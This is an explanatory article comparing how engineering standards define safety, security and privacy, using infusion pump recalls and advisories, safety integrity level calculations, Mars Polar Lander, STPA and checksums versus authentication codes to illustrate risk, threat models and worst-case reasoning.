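# Safety, Security and Privacy: Their Definitions in Engineering and Their Use in AI Safety

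## What do safety, security and privacy each protect?

Safety, security and privacy are properties that engineers try to give the systems people depend on, such as aircraft, power stations and hospital software. Safety engineers try to keep a system from injuring people or damaging its surroundings. Security engineers try to stop people from using, altering or reading a system without permission. Privacy engineers try to protect the people described in a system's data, and consider what others may do with that data. Each field has its own standards and criteria for sufficient proof. Researchers, companies and governments now also apply all three words to artificial intelligence, sometimes with different meanings.

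An infusion pump, which delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate, can need safety, security and privacy. Older pumps interacted only with the patient and the nurse. Newer ones exchange data with medication systems and health records over the hospital's wireless network, according to O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A software defect that causes an overdose is a safety problem, while an intruder changing the pump's settings over the network is a security problem. If the dosing records reveal a patient's illness, for example by listing a cancer drug beside the patient's name, that is a privacy problem. These problems can overlap, since an intruder who raises the dose also endangers the patient.

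### The basic vocabulary

An analysis of the pump must first define what counts as part of the pump. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the two. If the boundary is the pump's plastic case, the environment includes the patient, the nurse, the drug bag, the wireless network and the server that sends software updates. O'Brien and colleagues used a wider boundary in their risk assessment, which included the server, the network, data storage, remote access and the vendor's support. Neither boundary is the correct one, but the choice affects how a fault is classified. A corrupted message from the server is an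 outside disturbance under the narrow boundary and an internal defect under the wide one.

Safety engineering distinguishes hazards from harm. Harm is injury, damage or loss to people, property, the natural environment or other things of value. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. In April 2026 the manufacturer ICU Medical warned hospitals that its Plum Solo pump might fail to show an alert when a clinician programmed a dose beyond a "soft" limit, which the clinician may override. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists 13,613 pumps. The missing alert is a hazard. It can lead to harm, in this case an injury to the patient, only if someone also enters a wrong dose and overlooks it.

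Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of system safety, gives the mathematical version, which goes back to Abraham de Moivre in 1711: risk is the expected value of the severity of harm. To find it, an engineer multiplies the severity *s* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

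Suppose that one infusion in 100,000 causes a serious injury and that a hospital gives 200,000 infusions a year. The risk is then two serious injuries a year. The severities need not share a unit, so deaths, disabilities and property damage can be listed separately rather than converted into money. The chapter also warns against measuring risk only by averages, because the events that worry safety engineers most are often rare and extreme.

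Security specialists usually start with the asset, the thing of value they want to protect. Here that is the pump, its settings or its stored data. A threat is a possible cause of damage to the asset. It is usually a deliberate actor, but O'Brien and colleagues list unintentional misuse of pumps as a threat alongside targeted attacks and malware. A vulnerability is a weakness inside the system that lets an outside cause do damage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, defines risk in its web introduction to *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* as the potential for loss, damage or destruction of an asset when a threat exploits a vulnerability. This definition omits likelihood, but the full guide uses NIST's general definition of risk as a function of impact and likelihood.

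Vulnerabilities in infusion pumps are often basic. Most wireless pumps leave the factory with a default maintenance passcode, and some hospitals may never change it. *Baxter Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump (Update A)*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists missing encryption and missing authentication among the flaws in one manufacturer's pumps. An attacker who exploited the flaws could have read sensitive data and altered the configuration, so the same weaknesses exposed both the patient's records and the pump's behaviour.

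Whether a protection is useful depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. One threat model for the pump might describe an outsider who can capture wireless traffic and wants patient records. Another might describe a visitor at the bedside who knows the factory passcode, can reach the pump's USB port and wants to change the dose. Encrypting the wireless traffic helps against the outsider but not the visitor.

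In 2015 the FDA warned that an unauthorised user could reach Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump through a hospital network and change the dose (American Hospital Association, 2015). The agency urged hospitals to move to other pumps as soon as possible, although it knew of no such unauthorised access in a health care setting.

### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues separated three stages in how a system goes wrong. A fault is the cause, such as a mistake in the code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the error causes the system to stop providing correct service to its users.

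A 2026 pump recall closely fits the chain of fault, error and failure. Fresenius Kabi, which makes the Ivenix pump, issued software version 5.10.2 to repair two earlier defects, but the update introduced a new defect, which was the fault. It could cause pumps to hold a false value for battery health, which was the error. The value was typically 69%, and hospitals had instructions to replace batteries at 70% or below. The error could trigger a battery alarm that would shut the pump down within five minutes unless someone connected it to mains power, and the shutdown was the failure. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the company had reported no serious injuries from the defect as of 30 April.

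Faults can lie dormant for a long time. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* of February 2026 describes one of the Ivenix pump's earlier defects, which froze the screen only when someone typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as "0010", that exceeded the pump's programmed drug limits, and then pressed "Back" or "OK". If a second infusion began at the exact moment the primary one finished, an older defect made the pump later switch back to the primary infusion and run it at the old rate until someone stopped it or the bag was empty. The FDA's *Update on Alert* lists oversedation and unsuccessful resuscitation among the possible results, although the company had reported no injuries. This defect could therefore cause the overdose from the opening example without an intruder.

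The chain can also stop before it reaches a failure. The system may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or a redundant component may mask it. If the chain does reach a failure, it can continue in a larger system. When a pump shuts down, its failure is a fault in the ward, which is itself a system for treating a patient. If the ward has a spare pump available, it may still treat the patient without failing.

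Attacks follow the same course. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to do harm, and an attack as a malicious external fault (malice is one of several criteria they use to classify faults). In an attack on the Symbiq pump, the vulnerability would be a weakness in its network access, and the attack would be the intruder's command. The altered dose setting would be the error, and the wrong flow of drug into the patient would be the failure.

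The written specification does not settle what counts as a failure. A pump that follows its specification exactly still fails if the specification left out something the pump's function required, and people may notice the omission only from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people can therefore dispute whether something is a failure, and that identifying one may take judgement.

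Other engineers use the same words in a different order. *Definitions and Terminology* uses "error" for mistakes in specification, design, implementation, operation and maintenance, so a design error may be the origin of a failure. In the 2004 scheme, that origin would be a fault. Avižienis and colleagues use "threat" for faults, errors and failures in general, including those that have already happened, while security specialists mostly use it for something that might happen.

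### Where the three properties sit in the scheme

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues brought together specialists in dependability and security. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, and its specialists had realised that accidental faults were only part of their problem. Security specialists had concentrated on secrecy and had realised that they needed to give more attention to unauthorised changes and to keeping systems in service. The taxonomy has six attributes, two of which belong to both fields.

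| Attribute | Meaning | On the pump | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The pump starts when the nurse needs it | Both |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The infusion runs to its end | Dependability |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | No patient dies of an overdose | Dependability |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Dose limits stay as the pharmacy set them | Both |
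| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | The hospital can install corrected software | Dependability |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure | Outsiders cannot read the patient's name and drug | Security |

The definition of safety depends on what counts as "catastrophic". Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or too great to compare with it. In a minor failure, the harm and the benefit are of similar size. The same pump shutdown may briefly delay treatment for a stable patient on routine fluids, by a few minutes, or may kill a critically ill patient on a drug that wears off quickly. So nobody can judge the pump's safety without knowing something about the patient. Some competing definitions in safety engineering start from risk instead.

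Security in this scheme requires confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each depends on what is authorised. Availability counts only for authorised actions, and an improper alteration means an unauthorised one. A pump that accepts a new dose setting from anyone on the network is highly available, but it is insecure because it accepts unauthorised changes. A nurse who is authorised to set the dose but mistypes it has breached none of the three, even if the patient dies.

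Privacy is not on the list of attributes. Avižienis and colleagues add secondary attributes for security, such as accountability and authenticity, but privacy is not among their examples. The closest attribute is confidentiality, which they admit they gave less attention than it deserved for lack of space. Confidentiality does not fully protect privacy, however. If the hospital authorises an insurer to read the pump's dosing records, confidentiality is intact because the disclosure was authorised, but the patient may still have good reason to object.

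### Why the choice of word matters

Calling a problem one of safety, security or privacy helps to decide who deals with it and how. In August 2024 Fresenius Kabi wrote to customers about several defects in the Ivenix infusion pump. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* on that letter lists ordinary software faults and a cybersecurity vulnerability in the same table. The temporary advice for the faults was to watch the pump during an infusion or restart it, which is work for a nurse. An administrator would have to follow the advice for the vulnerability, which was to limit how many people are allowed to set up pumps on the management system.

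Safety and security also differ in their methods. Medical device makers have a standard for managing risk in general, ISO 14971, and a separate report, TIR57, that gives guidance on security risk. O'Brien and colleagues drew on both. They asked both safety and security staff to pay special attention to security risks that could injure a patient, because a team working from only one document could miss them.

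Engineers can count how often valves wear out and use that to estimate how often future ones will. But Avižienis and colleagues reported in 2004 that specialists considered such estimates unfeasible or not meaningful for security against deliberate attack, because they had no accepted basis in probability. They reported the same view of safety when the danger comes from accidental mistakes in development. Assessors therefore rely heavily on evidence about how a system was built.

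Regulators can change what counts as safety. In February 2026 the agency issued guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on what manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. The guidance is not binding, but according to the trade publication 24x7 it treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, so a manufacturer seeking approval for a pump should expect to show that it is secure as well as safe. The guidance sets five security objectives, which do not include privacy: authenticity, authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. In the United States a different law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, governs who may see the patient's dosing records.

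## How do engineers define safety?

The 2004 taxonomy defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. Many engineers instead use the definition in a technical standard, because a contract or regulator requires them to follow it. The standards differ in how much risk a safe system may still carry, who decides that, and which kinds of harm count.

### Absolute and relative definitions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered the study of accidents in software-controlled systems, defined safety as "freedom from accidents or losses". Johnson, in *Terminology*, compared this with Neil Storey's definition, that a safe system "will not endanger human life or the environment". Johnson asked whether "endanger" was subjective, and whether Leveson's wording left out incidents, which include near misses. If nurses catch every wrong dose from a ward's pumps in time, there are no accidents,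 but few people would call the pumps safe.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, also defines safety in absolute terms, as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness" or damage to equipment, property or the environment. On a literal reading, nothing that carries fuel or explosives would count as safe. The standard sets engineers the more modest goal of system safety, which means achieving acceptable risk within the limits set by cost, time and the system's military purpose.

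Other standards include that compromise in their definitions of safety. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" in *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. An earlier version, ISO/IEC (1990), used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but the new adjective changes little because the 2014 guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses "absence of unreasonable risk".

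Under a relative definition, a safe product can still injure someone. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". An absolute definition avoids this misunderstanding. It also separates whether a product is safe from whether it should be used, so a manufacturer can admit that a pump is not completely safe and still argue that hospitals should use it. But it doesn't give regulators a threshold for approving products.

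ISO/IEC 25010, a model of software quality, defines safety as the degree to which a product, under defined conditions, avoids "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered", according to the online guide *Safety*. Safety in this model has five parts: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Two of them refer to "unacceptable risk", so someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. "Fail safe" means that a product can put itself into a safe condition after a failure. This is difficult for an infusion pump, because stopping may harm a critically ill patient.

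### Who decides, and which harms count

In Guide 51, tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Those values can't be measured directly, so in practice the committee that writes a product standard, or the manufacturer, judges what risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC tell them to balance the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, and to consider cost. They should also review the tolerable level when new technology makes improvements affordable, so a product can stop being safe under this definition without changing.

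The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever risk a designated official is willing to accept without further measures. Before the official accepts a risk in either of the two highest classes, a representative of the system's users who holds equivalent rank must formally agree.

| Source | Current edition | Who judges the remaining risk | Harm to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson | None | Nobody, since any loss counts against safety | Anything whose loss matters to those involved |
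| MIL-STD-882E | 2012, with Change 1 of 2023 | A designated defence official | People, equipment, property, environment |
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Whoever sets the target, by society's values | People, property, environment |
| Guide 51 | Third, 2014 | Standards committee or manufacturer, by society's values | People, property, environment |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Manufacturer, by society's moral views | People only |
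| ISO/IEC 25010 | Second, 2023 | Not stated | People, property, environment |

Several of these texts are being revised. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. ISO/IEC began a periodical review of Guide 51 in October 2024. A 2024 briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association reported 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and described a possible successor, 882F.

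Revising a safety standard can change which harms it covers. The 2012 military standard defines a mishap mainly as an event that causes unintentional harm, which already included accidents that harm the public. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes how Change 1 added civilian harm from military operations during hostilities, which a weapon can cause while working as designed. The policy behind the change called for design features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch.

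### Severity and likelihood categories

A relative definition needs a way to estimate risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers put each hazard into a severity category and a likelihood category, then look up the combination in a matrix.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
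| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Marginal" includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000 but less than $1 million. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million.

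The matrix is quick to use, but it can give very different accidents the same rating. "Catastrophic" is the highest severity category, so an accident that kills 300 people gets the same severity as one that kills a single person. In the bottom row, a death and a $100,000 loss are both rated Medium.

A sixth likelihood level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. The Department of Defense does not let engineers assign this level based on training, warnings or protective equipment. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard through design, then make it less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt an accident, then add warnings, and finally use procedures and training. On an infusion pump, a limit that blocks an excessive dose would therefore rank above an alert that a nurse can override.

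### From a tolerable rate to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 uses numerical targets. They apply to safety functions, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve that together cut off the flow into a chemical tank when the pressure gets too high. Engineers begin with how often the tank would reach a dangerous pressure. Suppose this happens 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and that the tank will burst each time unless the function works. Suppose also that the company and its regulator will tolerate a burst 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If *p* is the probability that the function fails when needed, then:

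rate of bursts = rate of dangerous pressure × *p*

0.0001 = 0.2 × *p*

*p* = 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005

The function may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. For functions that act rarely, the bands are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
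| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The tank needs level 3, but that result depends on what else protects it. If the tank also had a separate relief valve that worked 99 times in 100, dangerous pressure would get past the valve only 0.002 times a year. The function could then fail on 1 demand in 20, which is level 1. This calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently. If both rely on the same pipe and the pipe blocks, the true risk is much higher.

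The tolerable rate comes from outside the standard. IEC's *Functional safety* draft (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, does not prescribe a level for any function, but it limits what engineers may claim for a single electronic system. They may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or, for a function in frequent or constant use, one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). These limits reflect what is thought achievable at present for relatively complex systems, and simpler ones may do better.

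### Random and systematic failures

A random failure happens when a part breaks down at an unpredictable moment, usually through wear or corrosion. Engineers can turn the recorded rate of such failures into a probability. If a valve gives no sign that it has stuck, it stays stuck on average for half the time between tests, so:

*p* ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

With one test a year, a *p* of 0.0005 requires a failure rate of 0.001 a year, or one stuck valve a year for every 1,000 in service. Testing twice as often would allow twice the failure rate. Either way, the valve alone would use up the whole target, which it must share with the sensor and controller.

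A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or use, and happens again whenever the same conditions occur. The Ivenix pump that froze after certain entries, such as "0010", failed in this way. The cause was a software defect rather than wear, so every pump with the same version would freeze after the same entries. Installing a second identical pump as a backup helps if a motor wears out, but not against this defect. Hardware can also fail systematically, for example when a designer chooses a valve that is too small, and engineers cannot detect that mistake from the valve's wear rate.

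Failure probabilities suit hardware better than software. The Department of Defense calls the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" to determine, and rejects historical data as a basis for it. Under its standard, engineers instead assess how severe the result of a failure could be and how much control the software has. If software could cause a death and nothing else could intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they skip any of this work, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

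The IEC takes a similar approach. It accepts that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", but lets engineers treat the numerical target as met once they have followed all the standard's requirements. So for software, "level 3" mainly describes how carefully people built and checked it. The link between that care and a failure rate of 5 in 10,000 is based on industrial experience and judgement.

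Engineers can estimate how often software will fail by testing it, but this can take thousands of tests. Software that failed on more than 5 in 10,000 demands would have only about a 1% chance of passing 9,200 tests in a row. The tests must be a fair sample of the demands the software will meet in service, which is hard to arrange for rare emergencies. If a real emergency occurred once every five years, it would take 46,000 years to observe 9,200 of them. Strictly, engineers would also have to repeat the tests after each change to the code.

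### When the estimate is uncertain

*Definitions and Terminology* defines safety as "the contrary of risk", so anyone who knows the risk also knows the safety. The chapter puts the risk of dying on German roads at about 1 in 15,000 a year, which makes the safety 14,999 in 15,000. Engineers may have strong or weak evidence for the same number.

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson rejected the definition of safety as the opposite of risk. They argued that safety depends on the severity and probability of harm, and also on how uncertain our knowledge of them is. Two systems with the same estimated risk can differ in safety if one estimate is much less certain.

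Imagine two pumps. Millions of infusions show that the first causes a serious injury once in 10,000 uses. The second is new. Its engineers think there is a 90% chance that its rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 91 in 100,000. The average is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10 in 100,000

That equals the first pump's rate. But a hospital that buys the second pump has a one in ten chance of getting a device about nine times as dangerous as the first pump. Möller, Hansson and Peterson would consider the second pump less safe.

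For a single infusion, the average already accounts for the uncertainty, since the patient faces the same chance of injury from either pump. Over many infusions the uncertainty matters, because if the second pump is bad, it will injure patients at the higher rate everywhere until someone notices. Knowing about the uncertainty also helps the hospital decide what to do next, since further trials could settle whether the second pump is bad but would reveal little about the first. The military risk matrix has no separate place for this information. Engineers can allow for weak evidence by choosing a more pessimistic likelihood category, but the final rating will not show why they did so.

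### Why safety is not reliability

Better evidence about a system's parts would still not establish that the system is safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists seven lessons from Leveson's work, the first of which is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A railway signal that often turns red for no reason is unreliable and delays trains, but it can still be safe. An unsafe system with reliable parts is harder to spot, because every part seems to be in order.

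Leveson's example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to detect the ground so that its software could switch off the descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the movement could make the sensors briefly signal a landing. Engineers knew about this effect, which was not a defect in the legs. The software stored the signal, treated it as a touchdown when it began checking for one at about 40 metres, and switched off the engines, so the lander fell to the surface. NASA's reviewers judged this the most probable cause but could not confirm it, because the lander sent no data during the descent.

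According to Leveson, the legs and the software both met their requirements. The designers had not considered how unfolding the legs would affect the software that controlled the engines. More reliable sensors would still have passed on the false signal.

Leveson's point holds for reliability in the narrower sense that engineers use when they test a part against its requirements, which is the sense behind most component failure rates. Someone could still argue that the software was unreliable, because under the 2004 taxonomy a system can fail even though it follows its specification, and the lander as a whole plainly failed.

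Nobody was aboard the lander, so its loss would not count as harm under the definition in ISO 26262, the car standard. It does count for Leveson and for the US military, whose definition includes the loss of equipment. ISO 26262 also covers only hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. ISO later published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that vehicles create without malfunctioning.

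### Safety as a property of the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes safety as an emergent property, which means that it belongs to a system as a whole and arises from how the system's parts interact. For example, an engineer cannot tell whether a rate of 5 millilitres an hour is safe by inspecting only the infusion pump, because that also depends on the drug, the patient and whether the nurse can notice a mistake in time.

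Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or software, must keep the system out of hazardous states. Dobbe explains that the controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about the current state and a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. For example, Mars Polar Lander's software modelled the lander as being on the ground when it was 40 metres up.

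System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. Analysts first decide which losses matter and which system states could lead to them. For the lander, the loss is the spacecraft, and one hazard is that the engines are off while it is still above the ground. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, here that the engines must keep running until touchdown.

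Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and which feedback each controller receives. The lander's diagram would show the software controlling the engines and receiving feedback from the leg sensors and a radar. A hospital ward's diagram would also include nurses, pharmacists, managers and the regulator.

The analysts then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Dobbe gives four types of control error.

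| Type of error | Example on the lander |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The engines keep running after touchdown and tip the lander over |
| A command is unsafe | The software switches off the engines high above the ground |
| A command comes at the wrong time | The software releases the parachute before the lander has slowed enough |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The engines brake too briefly |

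In the final step, the analysts look for scenarios that could produce each error. They ask what could make the software wrongly register a touchdown, and a full answer would include the unfolding legs. They could then require the software to discard any touchdown signal from before the final descent. The software would still need the leg sensors after that, because the engines must stop promptly after a real landing. The analysts don't assume in any of these steps that a part has broken.

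Analysts using STPA can miss a scenario if they leave an interaction out of the diagram. In the lander's case, somebody would still have had to know that unfolding legs disturb the sensors. STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson regards this as an advantage, because she thinks people often understand risk better without them. But the owner of the chemical tank, who must show a regulator that the tank will burst no more than once in 10,000 years, would need failure rates for the sensor, the controller and the valve.

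## How do engineers define security?

The chemical tank's owner collects failure rates for sensors and valves that break down by chance. Those rates don't cover an intruder who switches off the controller just as the pressure rises. Security engineers have to plan for that intruder, but some of their main definitions don't mention attackers.

### Properties, adversaries and assets

Organisations use the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards to manage information security. A draft of the family's current overview defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines confidentiality and availability in terms of authorisation, as the 2004 taxonomy does, but defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness".

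On this wording, the authorised nurse who mistypes a dose does breach integrity, because the pump now holds an inaccurate dose. ISO/IEC also list human error, fire and flood as threats to information, alongside espionage and sabotage. If a fire destroys a hospital's only copy of its dosing records, availability is lost whether the cause was arson or faulty wiring. But the definition covers only information, so a vandal who cuts the pump's tubing can stop an infusion without breaching information security.

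The previous edition, ISO/IEC (2018), defined an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain access to it or use it without authorisation. ISO/IEC (2026) replaced that edition in July and is "no longer a terminology document". The draft of the new edition defines only 13 terms, and "attack" is not one of them.

Other definitions put more emphasis on adversaries. Ross Anderson, who taught the subject at Cambridge, described security engineering as building systems that remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. Engineers in other fields already deal with error and mischance, but to deal with malice, security engineers must also study past attacks and think like an opponent, a skill Anderson compared to a chess player's. *Schneider on Security* (2007), a draft textbook chapter, uses a narrower definition that limits computer security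 to resisting attacks. It treats component failures, design flaws and operator errors, such as the nurse's typing mistake, as separate obstacles to a trustworthy system.

A third approach starts from what the owner could lose. In *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, a NIST guide, Ross, Winstead and McEvilley (2022) define security as "freedom from those conditions that can cause the loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". The US military defines safety in similar words, as "freedom from conditions that can cause" death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The military definition lists particular harms, whereas an asset can be anything of value, including people, equipment, trade secrets and reputation, so a patient's death counts under both definitions but a stolen drug formula counts only under NIST's. The NIST definition also excludes losses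 with acceptable consequences. Ross and colleagues give the example of a flat tyre on a vehicle used only off-road, when its owner has no trip planned.

Neither definition mentions intent. The Department of Defense introduces it in the foreword to its standard, where it writes of protecting people from "accidental" death and injury. Ross and colleagues instead assess a loss separately from its cause. If strangers obtain a company's data, the loss is the same whether a thief copied it or an employee put it on a public website by mistake.

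Read literally, this definition makes most of safety a part of security. In *System Security*, Winstead, Chan and Willett defend this wide scope. They argue that engineers cannot control what attackers do, but can control how the system behaves and how far a loss spreads. They add that owners usually care more about the loss than about who or what caused it. This is a good reason to plan for attacks and other causes of loss together. But an engineer told only that a system must be "secure" in this sense does not know whether to expect an attacker, and that affects which tests and calculations are worth doing.

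### Policies and threat models

Ross and colleagues use authorisation to bring security closer to its usual meaning. Their main objective is for a system to do only what its users and designers intend. Somebody has to write down what that includes in a security policy, which is a set of rules for which subjects (people or running programs) may perform which operations on which objects (such as files). A policy for the infusion pump might let pharmacists change the dose limits and let nurses set a dose within them.

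That policy does not mention the manufacturer's technician. Ross and colleagues recommend refusing anything that the policy does not explicitly allow, so the technician would have no access until someone added a rule. They also require the system to check every access against the rules, and see no basis for claiming that a system is secure without such checks. Some policies are stated mathematically, such as noninterference, which requires that secret activity not affect what an outsider can observe.

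People can enforce a policy correctly and still fail if the policy permits the wrong things. On 11 September 2001, the rules at US airports allowed passengers to carry short knives onto aircraft, so screeners who let the hijackers through with such knives were following the policy.

A security claim also needs a threat model. One example is the claim that a pump will reject any dose message that changes on its way from the pharmacy's server. Suppose the server sends the digits 125, meaning 12.5 millilitres an hour, and protects them with a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. If the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the digits, the server sends 8 after 125, because 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. If electrical noise turns the 2 into a 7, the pump calculates 1 + 7 + 5 = 13, gets a checksum of 3 instead of 8, and rejects the message.

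An intruder on the network who wants the pump to run at 92.5 millilitres an hour can calculate 9 + 2 + 5 = 16 and send 925 followed by 6, which the pump accepts. Real checksums use longer values and better arithmetic, and miss far fewer accidental changes than this one. But they don't stop the intruder either, because anyone can calculate them.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, who define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, use the checksum to illustrate safety and a message authentication code to illustrate security. The code is also a short value attached to the message, but calculating it requires a secret key as well as the message:

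checksum = *C*(message)

authentication code = *M*(message, key)

The server and the pump share the key. When a message arrives, the pump calculates the code and compares it with the one in the message. An intruder can still change 125 to 925 but cannot produce the matching code without the key.

| What might change the message | Does the pump reject it with a checksum? | Does the pump reject it with an authentication code? |
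|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise | Almost always | Almost always |
| An intruder without the key | No | Almost always |
| An intruder who has copied the key from a pump | No | No |

So whether the claim about the pump is true depends on the threat model. In a fourth case, an intruder records yesterday's genuine message and resends it today. The message has not changed, so the claim is still true, but the patient receives yesterday's dose. To prevent this, the engineers need a stronger claim, that the pump accepts only current messages, and a mechanism to support it, such as a serial number in each message.

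The checksum is still useful where noise is the only danger. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recommends evaluating a protective measure separately with and without an adversary, because a measure that attackers can defeat may still prevent many accidents.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a program fails on one particular input, and that this input turns up by chance once in a million operations. At 10,000 operations a day, the program will fail about once every 100 days:

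1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

An attacker who knows the input and can enter it will succeed on the first attempt. Qi and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks. For example, the Ivenix pump froze after certain entries, including "0010". A nurse would rarely type two leading zeros by accident, but anyone at the keypad who had read the FDA's notice could easily have tried it deliberately.

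The two situations need different calculations. For accidents, engineers can use the expected harm, in which a rare input counts for little. For attacks, they consider every input *x* that the attacker can supply and take the greatest harm *h*(*x*) that any of them causes:

worst-case harm = largest *h*(*x*) among those inputs

Qi and colleagues describe security as a minimax problem, in which the designer tries to minimise the maximum harm an adversary can cause. A designer who minimises expected harm may choose a different system. For example, suppose one controller fails only on a one-in-a-million input, while another fails at random in one operation out of 100,000, whatever the input, because of electrical noise in its circuits. At 10,000 operations a day, the first fails every 100 days on average and the second every 10, so the first is better against accidents. But an attacker who can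 choose the inputs can make the first fail immediately, and gains nothing by choosing inputs for the second.

The worst case also depends on the threat model. If engineers assume an attacker who can do anything, every system is insecure and the calculation can't help them choose between designs. They have to assume which inputs the attacker can supply, and they may be wrong.

Random testing is also much less useful against attackers. The program with the one-in-a-million trigger fails 500 times less often than the target for the tank's safety function allows, but the 9,200 random tests that would support that target have less than a 1% chance of including the trigger. Security testers therefore also carry out penetration tests, using what they know about a system to search for vulnerabilities. Finding one shows that the system is insecure, but testers who find none may have missed something,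 and Ross and colleagues accept that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

Even so, security engineers rely on probability where they control the source of chance. If an authentication code has 128 bits and the attacker can only guess, each guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. This figure depends on the defender choosing the key at random and keeping it secret. Calculating it doesn't require predicting how often an attacker will try, which is much harder.

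### Ladkin's objection to probability

Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer-based systems, objected to a 2017 draft guide on including security in international standards. The IEC's general vocabulary bases its definition of risk on probability, as is usual in safety engineering. Ladkin argued in *The Notion of Security Risk* that such a definition does not suit security.

One of Ladkin's examples is a residual-current device, which cuts off the electricity when current leaks from a circuit. Some of these devices contain software that engineers can update after installation. Suppose experience shows that one model malfunctions once a year, and engineers accept that risk in their safety analysis. An intruder then gets in through the building's smart meter and reprograms the device to malfunction. Staff reset it each time, but the intruder reprograms it again the next day. The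 hazard now occurs 365 times as often as the engineers assumed, although no part is wearing out any faster.

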